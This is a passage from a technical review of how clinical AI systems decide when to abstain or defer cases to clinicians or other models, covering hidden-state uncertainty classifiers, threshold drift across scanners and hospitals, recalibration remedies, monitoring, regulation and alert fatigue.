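| Average of the two | 0.94 | 0.997 |

The last column averages accuracy over different deferral rates. The hidden-state classifier did better than stated confidence on both measures, and averaging the two signals added little. All the areas are close to 1, partly because answering "no" every time would be right for about 95% of findings. The test set also has only 540 findings, equivalent to 30 reports, and came from the same source as the training data.

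When the model defers, the reader sees its probability and the main reasons for and against the narrowing being present, one of each. Strong and colleagues tried this with 20 biomedical researchers, none of them spine specialists, on the 30 most uncertain findings. Participants answered first and saw the guidance only if they disagreed with the model. Every participant's accuracy improved, and their average accuracy with guidance was higher than their own without it and higher than the model's alone.

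The pilot can't show whether the written reasons helped, because it had no comparison group that was told only that the model disagreed. On a yes-or-no question, that alone reveals the model's answer. Participants also got no guidance when they and the model made the same mistake.

### Deferral to another model

*L2D-Clinical* (Kondadadi and Ortega, 2026) defers uncertain cases to a second language model, GPT-5-nano, instead of to a clinician. The first model is a smaller text classifier. In one task it looks for drug side effects in sentences from case reports, and in the other it sorts treatment outcomes in discharge summaries. A logistic regression on 18 features, such as the classifier's output entropy and the length of the text, predicts when the classifier is wrong.

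Output entropy had the largest weight in both tasks, 0.82 and 0.91. Two other output scores, the top probability and its lead over the runner-up, had the next largest weights. In the side-effect task, which has only two classes, the three scores rank cases identically, so their separate weights mean little. Together, though, the three scores clearly mattered more than the text features. The system had no hidden-state feature, so the result doesn't show that output entropy would outperform one.

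Sending 7% of the side-effect sentences to GPT-5-nano raised F1 from 0.911 to 0.928, and sending 16.8% of the treatment outcomes raised it from 0.887 to 0.980. A plain confidence threshold achieved much of the same gain, with F1 scores of 0.921 and 0.971. The outcome task was probably easier than it would be on real records, because Kondadadi and Ortega kept only cases where two other language models agreed on the label.

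Output confidence can also help decide which cases to defer to people. Ali, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives*, combined it with fixed rules that check whether the symptoms support the diagnosis and whether the language of the note raises the risk of error. On 5,000 past orthopedic notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi, accuracy was 71.5% with no deferral and 84.4% on the 72.3% of notes the system accepted. The system's predictions were wrong on about 62% of the notes it deferred.

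### Tests on familiar questions

Phillips and colleagues compared the scores directly, using four language models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Their hidden-state classifier used the last token before the answer. The table shows the average AUROC for detecting wrong answers on two medical question sets.

| Score | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among ten answers | 0.76 | 0.70 |
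| Hidden-state classifier | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Classifier and disagreement combined | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Hidden states did better than token probability but worse than disagreement among repeated answers, which requires ten extra runs of the model and a grouping step. Each test set had only about 150 questions, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance. Phillips and colleagues recommend combining the hidden-state classifier with disagreement, mainly because repeated answers can all be wrong in the same way. The combination raised the average AUROC on general trivia, but on both medical sets its AUROC was slightly lower than that of disagreement alone.

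Their thresholds also missed the target error rates. For targets of 5% to 30% on BioASQ, the actual error rate was off by an average of 11 percentage points with disagreement, 22 with the classifier and 28 with token probability. These averages include a penalty for thresholds that left every question unanswered.

The HARISSA results suggest that a classifier that uses the end of the answer might have done better. When Alkiek and colleagues deferred 10% of questions, their classifier left fewer wrong answers than three output-based scores did in three of four medical tests. In the fourth, it was about one percentage point worse than token probability. At the threshold they chose for MedQA, the system deferred 8.7% of questions and removed 32% of the wrong answers. Slightly more than half of the deferred answers were wrong, compared with 14% of all answers.

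### Questions from another source

Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, tested how well hidden-state classifiers work on unfamiliar text. They took 500 MedQA questions, paired each with a right and a wrong answer, and asked four language models whether each answer was correct. They trained the classifiers on textbook-style versions and tested them on other kinds of text.

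| Test questions | Change in average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Textbook style, as in training | (0.78) |
| Other medical specialties | −0.03 |
| Other writing styles | −0.10 |
| MMLU-medical, another exam set | −0.12 |
| MedMCQA, Indian entrance exams | −0.21 |

Clinical shorthand was the hardest writing style for all four models, a concern for software meant to read patient notes. On MedMCQA, the AUROC was only 0.52 to 0.60, close to guessing. Rewriting 100 of those questions in the MedQA format made no difference. Mishra and colleagues suspect the cause is how the exam's writers constructed the wrong answers.

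Across the four writing styles, the hidden-state classifier beat agreement among repeated answers by 0.06 to 0.11 and token entropy by 0.13 to 0.31. A simpler score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "yes" when asked whether an answer is correct. It did about as well as the classifier on the two larger models and lost less accuracy when the writing style changed. The published comparison doesn't include output scores on the other exam sets, so it doesn't show which kind of score would perform best there.

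The best cutoff varied even more than the ranking did. For one language model, the cutoff that maximized Youden's J ranged from 0.04 to 1.00 depending on the writing style. These tests also used answers supplied by the researchers, and a model's own mistakes may look different.

The results give some reason to doubt distance as a warning signal. Mishra and colleagues also tested the classifier on 84 questions that patients had posted online. These differed more from the training questions in surface wording than either exam set did. Yet for the two larger models, the classifier reached an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.70 on them, well above its results on MedMCQA. This evidence is indirect because the study didn't measure embedding distance or test whether the language models themselves answered worse.

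Hidden states don't seem to have a large advantage on longer answers either. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers trained the scores on ten question sets and tested them on six others, including MedMCQA. Average AUROC across all subjects was 0.60 for stated confidence, 0.64 for token statistics and 0.66 for the best hidden-state method. A separate classifier that used only the written reasoning reached 0.67. The researchers left out repeated answers because generating so much text several times would take too much computation.

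### What 1,000 local labels can buy

A hospital that adopts a hidden-state classifier from elsewhere can use its own graded answers to set a new threshold, or use some of them to retrain the classifier. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, compared these options for five models that answer questions about medical images. The classifiers had been trained on questions about everyday photographs. On radiology questions, the best classifier had an AUROC of 0.70, against 0.66 for token probability. On pathology questions, a different classifier did best, but its AUROC of 0.61 was lower than the 0.65 for token probability.

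The researchers then looked for thresholds that kept the error rate below 20% with 95% confidence. With 1,000 graded radiology questions and one threshold for all five models, they could accept 6.8% of answers by recalibrating one hidden-state classifier. Retraining the classifier on half the labels raised this to 37.6%. A score based on token entropy, the best option without retraining, let them accept 11.3%.

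Retraining isn't always the better choice for a single model. With 500 graded questions, one model could answer 48.7% of questions when all the labels went to setting the threshold, but only 5.1% when half went to retraining. A 20% limit is also loose for medical answers, and at 10% neither approach produced a shared threshold for all five models.

Even a retrained classifier can fail to detect that the model has ignored the image. On one question set, the researchers replaced the medical images with unrelated photographs and looked at the answers that stayed the same. Only P(True), and none of the trained classifiers, had given those answers lower scores.

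### No documented use in hospitals

There seems to be no published account of a hospital using a hidden-state threshold on a language model in patient care. The spine-report pilot used stored reports, and most of the other tests used exam questions or research datasets. COMPOSER-LLM does use a language model in hospital, but the model's role is to read notes when the sepsis prediction is uncertain.

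A hospital generally can't access the hidden states of closed products like those described earlier, so it would need an open model that it can run itself. Most of the models in these tests were open and had fewer than 35 billion parameters, and hidden-state scores may work differently on larger models.

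## Why a threshold set at one hospital fails at another

Suppose a model refers a case to a clinician when its internal uncertainty score exceeds 1.645. At the first hospital, the scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the model refers 5% of cases. A second hospital installs the same software, but its scanner raises every score by 1. Any case that would have scored above 0.645 at the first hospital now exceeds the cutoff, so the model refers about 26% of cases. A third hospital's scanner lowers every score by 0.5, so the model refers only 1.6% of cases there.

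The table assumes that each hospital takes 400 X-rays a day. It also assumes that the model's errors are rare and that, at the first hospital, their scores average 1 and have the same spread as the other scores.

| Hospital | Change in every score | Cases referred | Reviews per day | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 5% | 20 | 26% |
| Second | +1 | 26% | 104 | 64% |
| Third | −0.5 | 1.6% | 6 | 13% |

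The model can be equally accurate at all three hospitals. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change how cases are ranked, so the AUROC within each hospital is identical. Radiologists at the second hospital will notice the extra work. At the third, radiologists have less work than expected and the model has more silent failures, so the problem is easier to miss.

Threshold drift occurs when a fixed threshold produces a different abstention or error rate at another site or at a later time. It probably contributed to the extra false flags on outside liver scans and to COMPOSER's lower sensitivity in Emory's emergency department.

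Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026), in *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, ran commercial software on 22,673 mammograms from a Swiss screening program. The software scores each mammogram from 0 to 100 for suspicion of cancer. A cutoff of 23 flagged 23.5% of mammograms from Siemens machines and 22.7% from GE machines, but only 5.0% from Philips machines. Differences between the women don't seem to explain this, because scores from the Philips machines were still about 10 points lower after adjustment for age, breast density and other factors.

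At that cutoff, the program failed to flag 16 of the 115 cancers that radiologists had found. Twelve of the 16 were on Philips machines, which had taken only a quarter of the mammograms. According to an executive at the company that makes the program, most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines. The program's score is an output that estimates cancer risk, but a cutoff on an internal signal can fail in the same way.

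### A different scanner

Hospitals differ in their patients as well as their scanners, so a comparison between hospitals can't isolate the effect of the scanner. In *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem by scanning 449 prostate biopsy slides on two scanners. They trained a cancer detector on images from one scanner and used conformal prediction to set its thresholds. The error rate stayed within their chosen limits on images from that scanner, but exceeded every limit they tried on images of the same slides from the other scanner.

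The thresholds also failed on biopsies that two outside laboratories had prepared and scanned. They worked much better on unusual tissue from a familiar source. In 179 biopsies with rare cancers or benign tissue that resembles cancer, the system flagged 80% for a pathologist, compared with 22% of ordinary biopsies. It made three errors on the unusual biopsies it answered and would have made 44 if it had answered them all. Olsson and colleagues computed their scores from the predicted probability, so output confidence can sometimes detect unusual tissue.

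Equipment also changes within a hospital. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's mammography software at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. The researchers had chosen the cutoffs using mammograms from about 2016 but ran the test in late 2023 and early 2024. At one screening service, the software marked 11.3% of women for recall (further tests), while the first human reader marked 3.8%. At the other, the rates were 12.3% and 5.3%.

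The software ranked mammograms equally well in both periods, with an AUROC of 0.98. A newer scanner was probably part of the cause. In the older data, the software marked 10.9% of women scanned on one Hologic model for recall, compared with 6.3% on its predecessor. Human readers had also become more selective, and the mix of patients had changed.

Scores can rise or fall when the equipment changes. Feature distances were higher on the outside scans in González and colleagues' lung test, but lower on the smartphone photographs in Tran's.

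### A different disease rate

A change in the disease rate can change how many patients exceed the threshold, even though it doesn't affect any individual patient's distance score. Suppose the threshold flags 3% of healthy patients and 10% of ill ones, because ill patients vary more. The model then abstains on 3.1% of cases if 2% of patients are ill, and on 4.2% if 17% are ill.

Output confidence has a more serious problem, because the predicted probability depends on the disease rate in the training data. Suppose a calibrated model learned from data in which 2% of patients had edema, and it gives an X-ray a 10% chance of edema. At a hospital where 17% of patients have edema, the odds of disease are about ten times higher:

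$$\frac{0.17/0.83}{0.02/0.98} \approx 10$$

The odds of edema on this X-ray rise from 1:9 to about 10:9, a probability of 53%. The software still reports "no edema" with 90% confidence, so the answer passes an abstention threshold of 80% even though it is wrong about half the time.

Correcting the probabilities requires an estimate of the local disease rate. *A General Framework for Abstention Under Label Shift* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2018) gives the example of a classifier that labels 0.01% of patients as ill before an outbreak and 1% during it. The true rate during the outbreak could be above or below 1%, because the model was calibrated at the old rate.

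If the model's sensitivity and specificity are known, its flags alone can give an estimate. A model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity flags 11.4% of patients when 2% are ill. If it starts flagging 21.9%, the new disease rate $r$ must satisfy

$$0.8r + 0.1(1-r) = 0.219$$

which gives 17%. Alexandari and colleagues make a similar estimate from the predicted probabilities, using a maximum-likelihood method that needs no local diagnoses. They then adjust each probability and abstain on the cases whose removal should most improve a chosen measure, such as sensitivity at a fixed specificity.

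The equation works only if the disease looks the same as before. If a new scanner doubled the false alarm rate to 20%, the model would flag 21.2% of patients even though the disease had become no more common. The equation would then give a disease rate of 16% instead of the true 2%.

### An updated model

Retraining a network can change what each hidden feature represents, so the stored means, covariance matrix and training vectors no longer apply. It can also change the scale of the score. If the features follow the bell-shaped distribution that the Mahalanobis distance assumes, the average squared distance for familiar cases is about equal to the number of features. With 512 features, 95% of familiar cases score below about 566. If the updated network has 1,024 features, a threshold of 566 would make it abstain on almost every case.

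Output scores often keep the same scale after an update, so a change in their meaning is harder to notice. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of Transpara, a commercial mammography program that scores each exam from 1 to 10, on the same 117,709 Norwegian exams. The two versions gave the top score to similar shares of all exams (10.1% for the older version and 10.7% for the newer one), but the newer version gave it to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found, compared with 87.1% for the older one.

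At the other end of the scale, the share of exams with the lowest score fell from 12.2% to 9.0% after the update. If a screening program let the software clear those exams by itself, radiologists would have to read about 3,800 more.

The number of patients above the cutoff can stay nearly the same even when different patients exceed it. The study included 200 interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screening rounds. The old version gave the top score to 90 of them and the new version to 89, but 23 had moved up to the top score and 24 had dropped out of it.

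### Why the conformal guarantee lapses

In the earlier example with 99 calibration cases, the conformal threshold had a 5% chance of rejecting a new familiar case. If a scanner adds 1 to every score, new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases, and that chance rises to about 26%. More calibration cases from the first hospital wouldn't help, because they would only give a more precise estimate of that hospital's scores.

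A threshold set at one hospital keeps its guarantee at another only if both the images and the mix of diagnoses match. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) describes a test that changed only the mix of diagnoses, by resampling familiar images in different proportions. The conformal guarantee failed because it holds for all patients together, not for each diagnosis. Suppose a model's conformal sets leave out the true diagnosis for 2% of healthy patients and 20% of ill ones. The overall failure rate is then 5% if one patient in six is ill, but 11% if half are.

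*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports an extreme failure in models of chronic kidney disease (CKD). The models produced sets of possible answers that were meant to contain the true answer for 90% of patients. In a second group of patients, from the US hospital database MIMIC, the sets contained it for only 22% to 25%. Two of the models gave a single answer for at least 99% of these patients, and about three-quarters of those answers were wrong. These two models hardly ever abstained, so the failure did not show up in their abstention rate.

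### Averages that hide a hospital

A threshold can also meet its target on average across many hospitals but miss it at most of them. If conformal sets contain the true outcome for 95% of patients at one hospital and 85% at another of the same size, the average meets a 90% target even though the second hospital falls short.

*Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift* (You, Ou and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 106,488 intensive care records from 82 hospitals. It predicted which patients would die in hospital, aiming for prediction sets that contained the true outcome for 90% of patients. It set separate thresholds for patients with and without a particular measurement, which some hospitals record much more often than others.

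With a logistic regression model, the separate thresholds brought the worse of the two groups 1.9 percentage points closer to the target when all test hospitals were pooled, but only 0.45 points closer on average when each hospital was assessed separately. Most of the difference arose because errors in opposite directions had canceled out in the pooled data. With another type of model, a pooled gain of 0.3 points became a loss of 0.2 points within hospitals, though both figures were small enough to be due to chance.

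One combination of model and thresholds also nearly met the overall target while failing for the patients who died. The true outcome was in 89.5% of all sets, but only 16.1% of the patients who died had "death" in their set. This was possible because fewer than 11% of patients died. Separate thresholds for each outcome and risk level raised the 16.1% to 90.8%, but 63.7% of patients then had both outcomes in their set, which amounts to abstaining on them.

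### When abstaining more makes the remaining answers worse

Moving a threshold can't correct a score that ranks cases badly. Srivastava, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Rescuing referral failures during automated diagnosis of domain-shifted medical images*, trained a model to detect diabetic eye disease on retinal photographs from the United States and tested it on photographs from India. The model referred the photographs with the highest output entropy. Its AUROC on the rest fell from 0.91 when it referred half of the Indian photographs to 0.82 when it referred 70%.

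The model confidently diagnosed disease in some healthy eyes in India. As it referred more photographs, these errors made up a growing share of the photographs it kept. Part of the drop in AUROC may also reflect how AUROC behaves when abstention changes the mix of patients, as in the earlier example of three risk groups. Accuracy was less affected, averaging 0.90 over all referral rates, compared with 0.86 when the model answered every case. On familiar US photographs, it averaged 0.95, compared with 0.89 when the model answered every case.

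One remedy, split referral, sends a clinician the same share of cases from each predicted diagnosis. If a model labels 300 of 1,000 photographs as diseased and the hospital wants to refer 20%, it refers the 60 least certain "diseased" photographs and the 140 least certain "healthy" ones. With a single threshold, nearly all 200 might have come from one group. With a different network, split referral raised the AUROC averaged over referral rates from 0.87 to 0.96 without using any local diagnoses.

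Domain-adversarial training with unlabeled local images raised it to 0.98. Both methods also helped on chest X-rays. But Tran's results suggest that this kind of training can weaken the differences between sites that an internal signal must detect.

### What each remedy needs

A hospital that adopts a model from elsewhere can adjust its threshold in four main ways, which differ mostly in how much local data they require.

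| Remedy | Local data | What it corrects | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile reset | A few hundred unlabeled cases | The abstention rate | A loss of accuracy |
| Recalibration | Several hundred labeled cases | The error rate that goes with each score | A score that ranks errors badly |
| Reweighting | Unlabeled cases that resemble some at the first hospital | A different mix of familiar patients | A new kind of scanner |
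| New reference set | Local cases, preferably ones the model got right | Distances that are high only because of the site | Errors on cases that now look familiar |

#### Resetting the percentile

The simplest remedy is to score recent local cases and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. At the second hospital in the opening example, this moves the threshold from 1.645 to 2.645 and cuts daily reviews from 104 to 20.

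The result depends on which cases are in the sample. With 250 local cases, the true abstention rate will usually be between 2.5% and 8%, or 10 to about 30 reviews a day. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) objects to the standard conformal guarantee because a hospital has only one calibration set, which can perform poorly by chance.

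Kelly and colleagues made a similar adjustment in London. After two weeks, they had too few confirmed diagnoses to measure accuracy, so they used the recall rate. They wanted the software to recall at most two percentage points more women than the first human reader. With new cutoffs, its recall rate was 6.7% at one service, two points above the human rate. At the other, it was still 10%, compared with 4.7% for the human reader.

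In a more elaborate version, *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) adjusts every score by matching each percentile of the new scanner's scores to the same percentile of the old scanner's. If the 95th percentile is 2.645 on the new scanner and 1.645 on the old one, a score of 2.645 becomes 1.645. In tests on mammograms, about 250 unlabeled cases were enough for the adjustment. On one new scanner, Youden's J for detecting cancer rose from 0.30 to 0.65. On two others, J hardly changed, but the adjustment restored the intended balance between sensitivity and specificity.

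Matching percentiles assumes the new hospital has about the same share of ill patients. If cancer is twice as common there, the method still puts the same share of mammograms above the cutoff, so some of the additional cancers may fall below it.

A threshold can also be reset as data change over time. *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Predictions for Safer Health AI Performance* (2025) describes a model that learned from quarterly batches of Mexican COVID-19 data. For each training period, the researchers ran the model repeatedly with random parts switched off and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the disagreement between runs. Performance on cases below the threshold stayed almost constant, and the flagged cases included most of the errors. A threshold that passes 95% of training cases can flag far more than 5% of later ones, so many cases may have needed review. The model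 also kept learning from new batches, so the results don't isolate the benefit of moving the threshold.

#### How a reset can hide a loss of accuracy

Suppose the second hospital's scanner also makes the model less accurate, so that it gets 200 of every 1,000 X-rays wrong instead of 50. With the old threshold, the software would refer about 260 of them, and the unusual workload might prompt someone to investigate. After a percentile reset, it would refer 50, the same number as at the first hospital, and would appear to be working normally. Even if the model had misread all 50, its other 150 errors would be silent failures.

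*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* shows how much a classifier's accuracy on digestive tract images can differ at the same abstention rate. When the classifier abstained on the 75% of familiar images it was least certain about, it classified all the rest correctly. When it abstained on 75% of images with unfamiliar resolutions, it misclassified 15% of the remaining images and missed 39% of the abnormal ones.

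That comparison probably overstates the effect of the shift. The classifier for the unfamiliar images was trained on images from a pool of 837, while the familiar-image test had a pool of about 5,400. Resolution is also only a rough proxy for a change of device, because it can vary with body part and disease.

#### Recalibrating with local diagnoses

With labeled local cases, a hospital can measure the error rate at each score and choose a threshold by the cost rule or an error limit. On the unfamiliar digestive tract images, temperature scaling with local labels reduced the average gap between the classifier's probabilities and the observed rates from 17 percentage points to 4. But the classifier's AUROC stayed at 0.72, because rescaling the probabilities doesn't change which images rank highest.

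Blum and colleagues had the same difficulty with the Philips mammography machines. They used Youden's J to choose a separate cutoff for each type of machine, which gave 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. The share of all mammograms flagged fell from 18.6% to 12.7%, and overall sensitivity rose slightly, from 83.8% to 85.4%. On the Philips machines, sensitivity rose from 66% to 77%, still well below the 94% that radiologists had achieved on those machines. Blum and colleagues suggest that some machines may be unsuitable for the software. They chose and tested the cutoffs on the same mammograms, so results on new mammograms would probably be slightly worse.

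The number of errors in the local sample limits how precisely a hospital can measure a threshold's sensitivity. If the model is wrong on 5% of cases, 300 labeled cases include only about 15 errors. If the threshold catches 12 of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of 52% to 96%.

#### Reweighting the old cases

Reweighting reuses the first hospital's calibration cases but counts some more heavily so that the mix resembles the new hospital's. Suppose 40% of X-rays at the first hospital are bedside images, compared with 80% at the new one. Each bedside image gets a weight of 2, and each standing image gets a weight of one-third. If the old threshold rejected 10% of bedside images and 1.7% of standing ones, it rejected 5% overall at the first hospital but would reject 8.3% at the new one. Setting the threshold at the weighted 95th percentile raises it and brings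 the rate back to 5%.

Giving more weight to the first hospital's cases that resemble the new hospital's requires no diagnoses from the new hospital, but the first hospital must have some similar cases. If it never used the new hospital's type of machine, it has no cases from that machine to weight more heavily. Srivastava and colleagues applied the same idea to training, giving more weight to US photographs that resembled the Indian ones. The AUROC averaged over referral rates was 0.85, slightly lower than without reweighting.

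#### Fitting a new reference set

A hospital can also compute the means and covariance matrix from its own cases, or add local cases to the set that a nearest-neighbor score searches. Either change prevents the software from flagging a patient just because the scanner is new.

A distance score could have flagged the portable X-ray on which the classifier missed the hypothetical patient's edema. But if the hospital adds a thousand images from the portable machine to the reference set, that X-ray will look typical. The classifier hasn't changed, so it will still report no edema, but now without a warning. It would be safer to add only local images that the classifier had read correctly, which requires someone to check its answers.

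### Using the abstention rate as an alarm

Software can track the abstention rate every day without anyone labeling a case. At 400 X-rays a day and a 5% rate, the hospital should expect 20 abstentions, with a standard deviation of about 4.4. Alarm limits set at three standard deviations would give a normal range of 7 to 33. A scanner that raises every score by 1 would produce about 104 abstentions and trigger the alarm on the first day. One that lowers every score by 0.5 would produce about six, so the alarm also needs a lower limit.

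If a hospital replaces only one of ten scanners, the total number of abstentions rises from 20 to about 28 a day, which is within the normal range. But the weekly total would rise from 140 to about 199, above a limit of about 175. Tracking each scanner separately would reveal the change sooner, because the new scanner takes 40 X-rays a day and would produce about 10 abstentions instead of two.

Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes. Kelly and colleagues found large differences from week to week in the patients and the results, which makes gradual drift hard to detect. But large differences between sites can show up quickly. Olsson and colleagues compared predictions for new biopsies with those in the calibration set. They needed 49 biopsies to detect the new scanner, but only 10 and 12 to detect the two outside laboratories.

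Hospitals can also monitor how far the average features of recent images are from those of the training images. In tests on mammograms from four types of scanner, breast density classifiers tended to do worse when a scanner's images were farther from the training images. Four scanner types are too few to predict accuracy at another hospital from this distance, but a large change in it would be a reason to check some cases.

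If the software resets the threshold to the 95th percentile every week, it always abstains on about 5% of cases, so an alarm based on the abstention rate would not work. The hospital should then track the threshold itself, because a rise from 1.645 to 2.645 is the same warning sign as a jump in abstentions under a fixed threshold.

Neither alarm would have worked for the kidney models, which almost never abstained. Detecting that kind of failure requires labels. A hospital could have clinicians check 100 randomly chosen answers each month and investigate if ten or more are wrong. If the true error rate is 5%, this would cause a false alarm in about 3% of months. If the error rate rises to 15%, the check would detect it in about 94% of months. Random selection matters because reviewing only the cases the model refers would miss the wrong answers it gives without abstaining.

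### Changing a threshold after approval

A hospital may not be free to change a threshold, because regulators may have approved it as part of the product. In the United States, a manufacturer generally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to authorize a predetermined change control plan, which describes future changes and how the manufacturer will test them. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission. A plan could, for example, allow a new threshold at each hospital if sensitivity on labeled local cases stays above a stated minimum.

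In the European Union, the organization that certified a device must approve changes that could affect its safety or performance. Under the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, a change that the manufacturer planned and included in the original assessment does not count as a substantial modification, so it does not require a new assessment.

Kelly and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring of mammography software and expect change control plans to support it. They think that new cutoffs can compensate for moderate drift, but that a large change in how machines produce images may require retraining the model.

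## Alert fatigue and how clinicians respond to abstention

A threshold determines how many cases a model passes to clinicians, but abstaining prevents harm only if clinicians handle those cases well. They may be too busy to review them, or they may misinterpret the abstention. They may also have alert fatigue, responding less to alerts because too many are uninformative.

### The work behind 114 flags

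Suppose a model gets 20 of 1,000 predictions wrong. A warning score with the same 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity as in the earlier disease example would flag 16 of the errors and 98 correct predictions, so about one in seven of its 114 flags would mark an actual error. How much work the flags create depends on what the software does with them.

The software can hide the 114 predictions, as COMPOSER does with indeterminate cases. Hiding them adds no reviews, and it reduces interruptions if the predictions would have appeared as alerts. But clinicians get no prompt to look at the 16 patients the model got wrong, and they also lose any correct alerts among the other 98.

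The software can instead show every prediction and add a warning to the 114 doubtful ones. Clinicians then have to read these warnings in the middle of other work. At one minute each, that takes almost two hours, most of it spent on predictions that were right.

A third design sends the 114 cases to a review queue. At five minutes each, the reviews take nine and a half hours, but they don't interrupt anyone at the bedside. A department can also schedule them and limit their number.

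Raising the score's specificity reduces needless work the most. At 98% specificity, needless flags fall from 98 to about 20, and nearly half of all flags are useful. Raising sensitivity to 100% instead would catch the other four errors but leave all 98 needless flags. With the best score for liver outlines, one in every four or five flags marked a failure, a better rate than in this example.

These figures hold only if clinicians act on every flag. If they ignored nine out of ten at random, they would catch fewer than two of the 20 errors.

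### Responses to frequent alerts

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites override rates above 90% for some drug warnings and describes how false alerts can make overriding a habit, so that clinicians also dismiss correct ones. *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts* reports a survey in which 76% of physicians found alerts helpful, but 81% felt overwhelmed by the number and 55% admitted to dismissing alerts without reading them. The researchers then removed two types of non-critical alert, about 13,000 a month, and prescribing did not change significantly. Those alerts had probably influenced few decisions, either because physicians ignored them or because the advice was unnecessary.

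False alerts also damage trust in the correct ones. Hospital clinicians interviewed for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* described overriding most interruptive alerts, whatever their merit, because so many were false. People involved in governing the alerts, however, thought a missing alert was a greater risk than too many alerts, which helps explain why hospitals choose sensitive settings.

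*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors. The effects were mostly negative in 30 of them and positive in 14. Several studies linked frequent, low-specificity alerts to slower or weaker responses, and in some cases staff turned the alarms off.

There is less direct evidence that the number of alerts causes the problem. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* describes a study of British nurses in which those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. The nurses with more alerts may also have had sicker patients or busier wards. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* cites a similar finding that providers paid less attention to each alert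 when there were more per visit.

Overriding an alert isn't always a sign of fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* points out that an alert may be a duplicate, or the clinician may have a good reason to disagree. In the example above, a clinician could override 86% of the flags and be right every time. To measure fatigue, a hospital therefore has to check whether clinicians still act on the useful flags.

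Timing matters too. In interviews for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, clinicians said they quickly dismiss alerts that appear when they open a patient's chart, because they opened it for another purpose. COMPOSER's alert appears when a clinician opens the chart.

### A sepsis alert with a low yield

*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) studied an alert that interrupts physicians and nurses in two county emergency departments in Houston. In 2023 the alert appeared in 7,183 of 145,885 visits, or about 20 a day. Of those patients, 550 developed sepsis within the next six hours, a positive predictive value of 7.6%. Staff saw about 13 alerts for each one that gave a timely warning. The alert also missed most cases, with a sensitivity of 14.7% over the same six-hour period.

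The predictive value rises to 31.4% if an alert counts as correct when the patient had sepsis at any time during the hospital stay. In the six-hour analysis, 1,703 of the alerts counted as false were for patients who had sepsis at another time. Some of those alerts came too late to help. About half of the septic patients with an alert had already developed sepsis when it appeared, so staff may have known about the problem.

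Even if an abstention rule removed half of the false alerts in the six-hour analysis without losing any correct ones, the predictive value would still be only 14%, about the same as for the 114 flags in the earlier example. Abstaining can reduce the burden of a weak alert, but it can't make up for a risk score that seldom identifies sepsis in time.

Ostermayer and colleagues raise alert fatigue as a concern, but they did not measure how clinicians responded.

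### Whether abstentions cause or relieve fatigue

No study appears to have measured whether clinicians tire of abstention flags. The evidence on drug warnings and monitor alarms makes it plausible that they would, especially if the flags interrupt them. However, an abstention flag calls for a decision the physician may have been about to make anyway, unlike a drug alert, which warns that an order may be wrong.

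The closest experiment tested the opposite possibility, that abstaining reduces the burden of evaluating advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) analyzed answers from 455 members of the public who each made eight personal finance decisions with AI advice. One group received advice on every decision, while the other saw "No advice available" on two randomly chosen decisions. The researchers then measured how often people accepted advice on the last two decisions, where both groups received it.

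The effect depended on how expert people thought they were. Among the roughly 30% who rated their own financial skills highest, the acceptance rate was 53% with abstention and 38% without. This group also reported less mental burden with abstention, 2.1 compared with 2.6 on a five-point scale. Among the rest, acceptance was 68% with abstention and 73% without, a difference that could be due to chance, and the burden was unchanged.

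Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in how often they accepted advice on decisions they had first got wrong. Early in the experiment, both groups accepted this advice at similar rates. Later, the rate fell from 57% to 41% in the group that always got advice but rose slightly in the group whose system sometimes abstained. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the difference to mental burden, but they estimate that burden accounts for only 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

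If clinicians react like the self-rated experts, hiding doubtful predictions could make them more receptive to the rest. The result is weak evidence about warnings or review queues, because an abstention in this experiment gave people less to read and no extra task. The sessions also lasted 15 minutes, whereas a nurse may see the same software every day for years.

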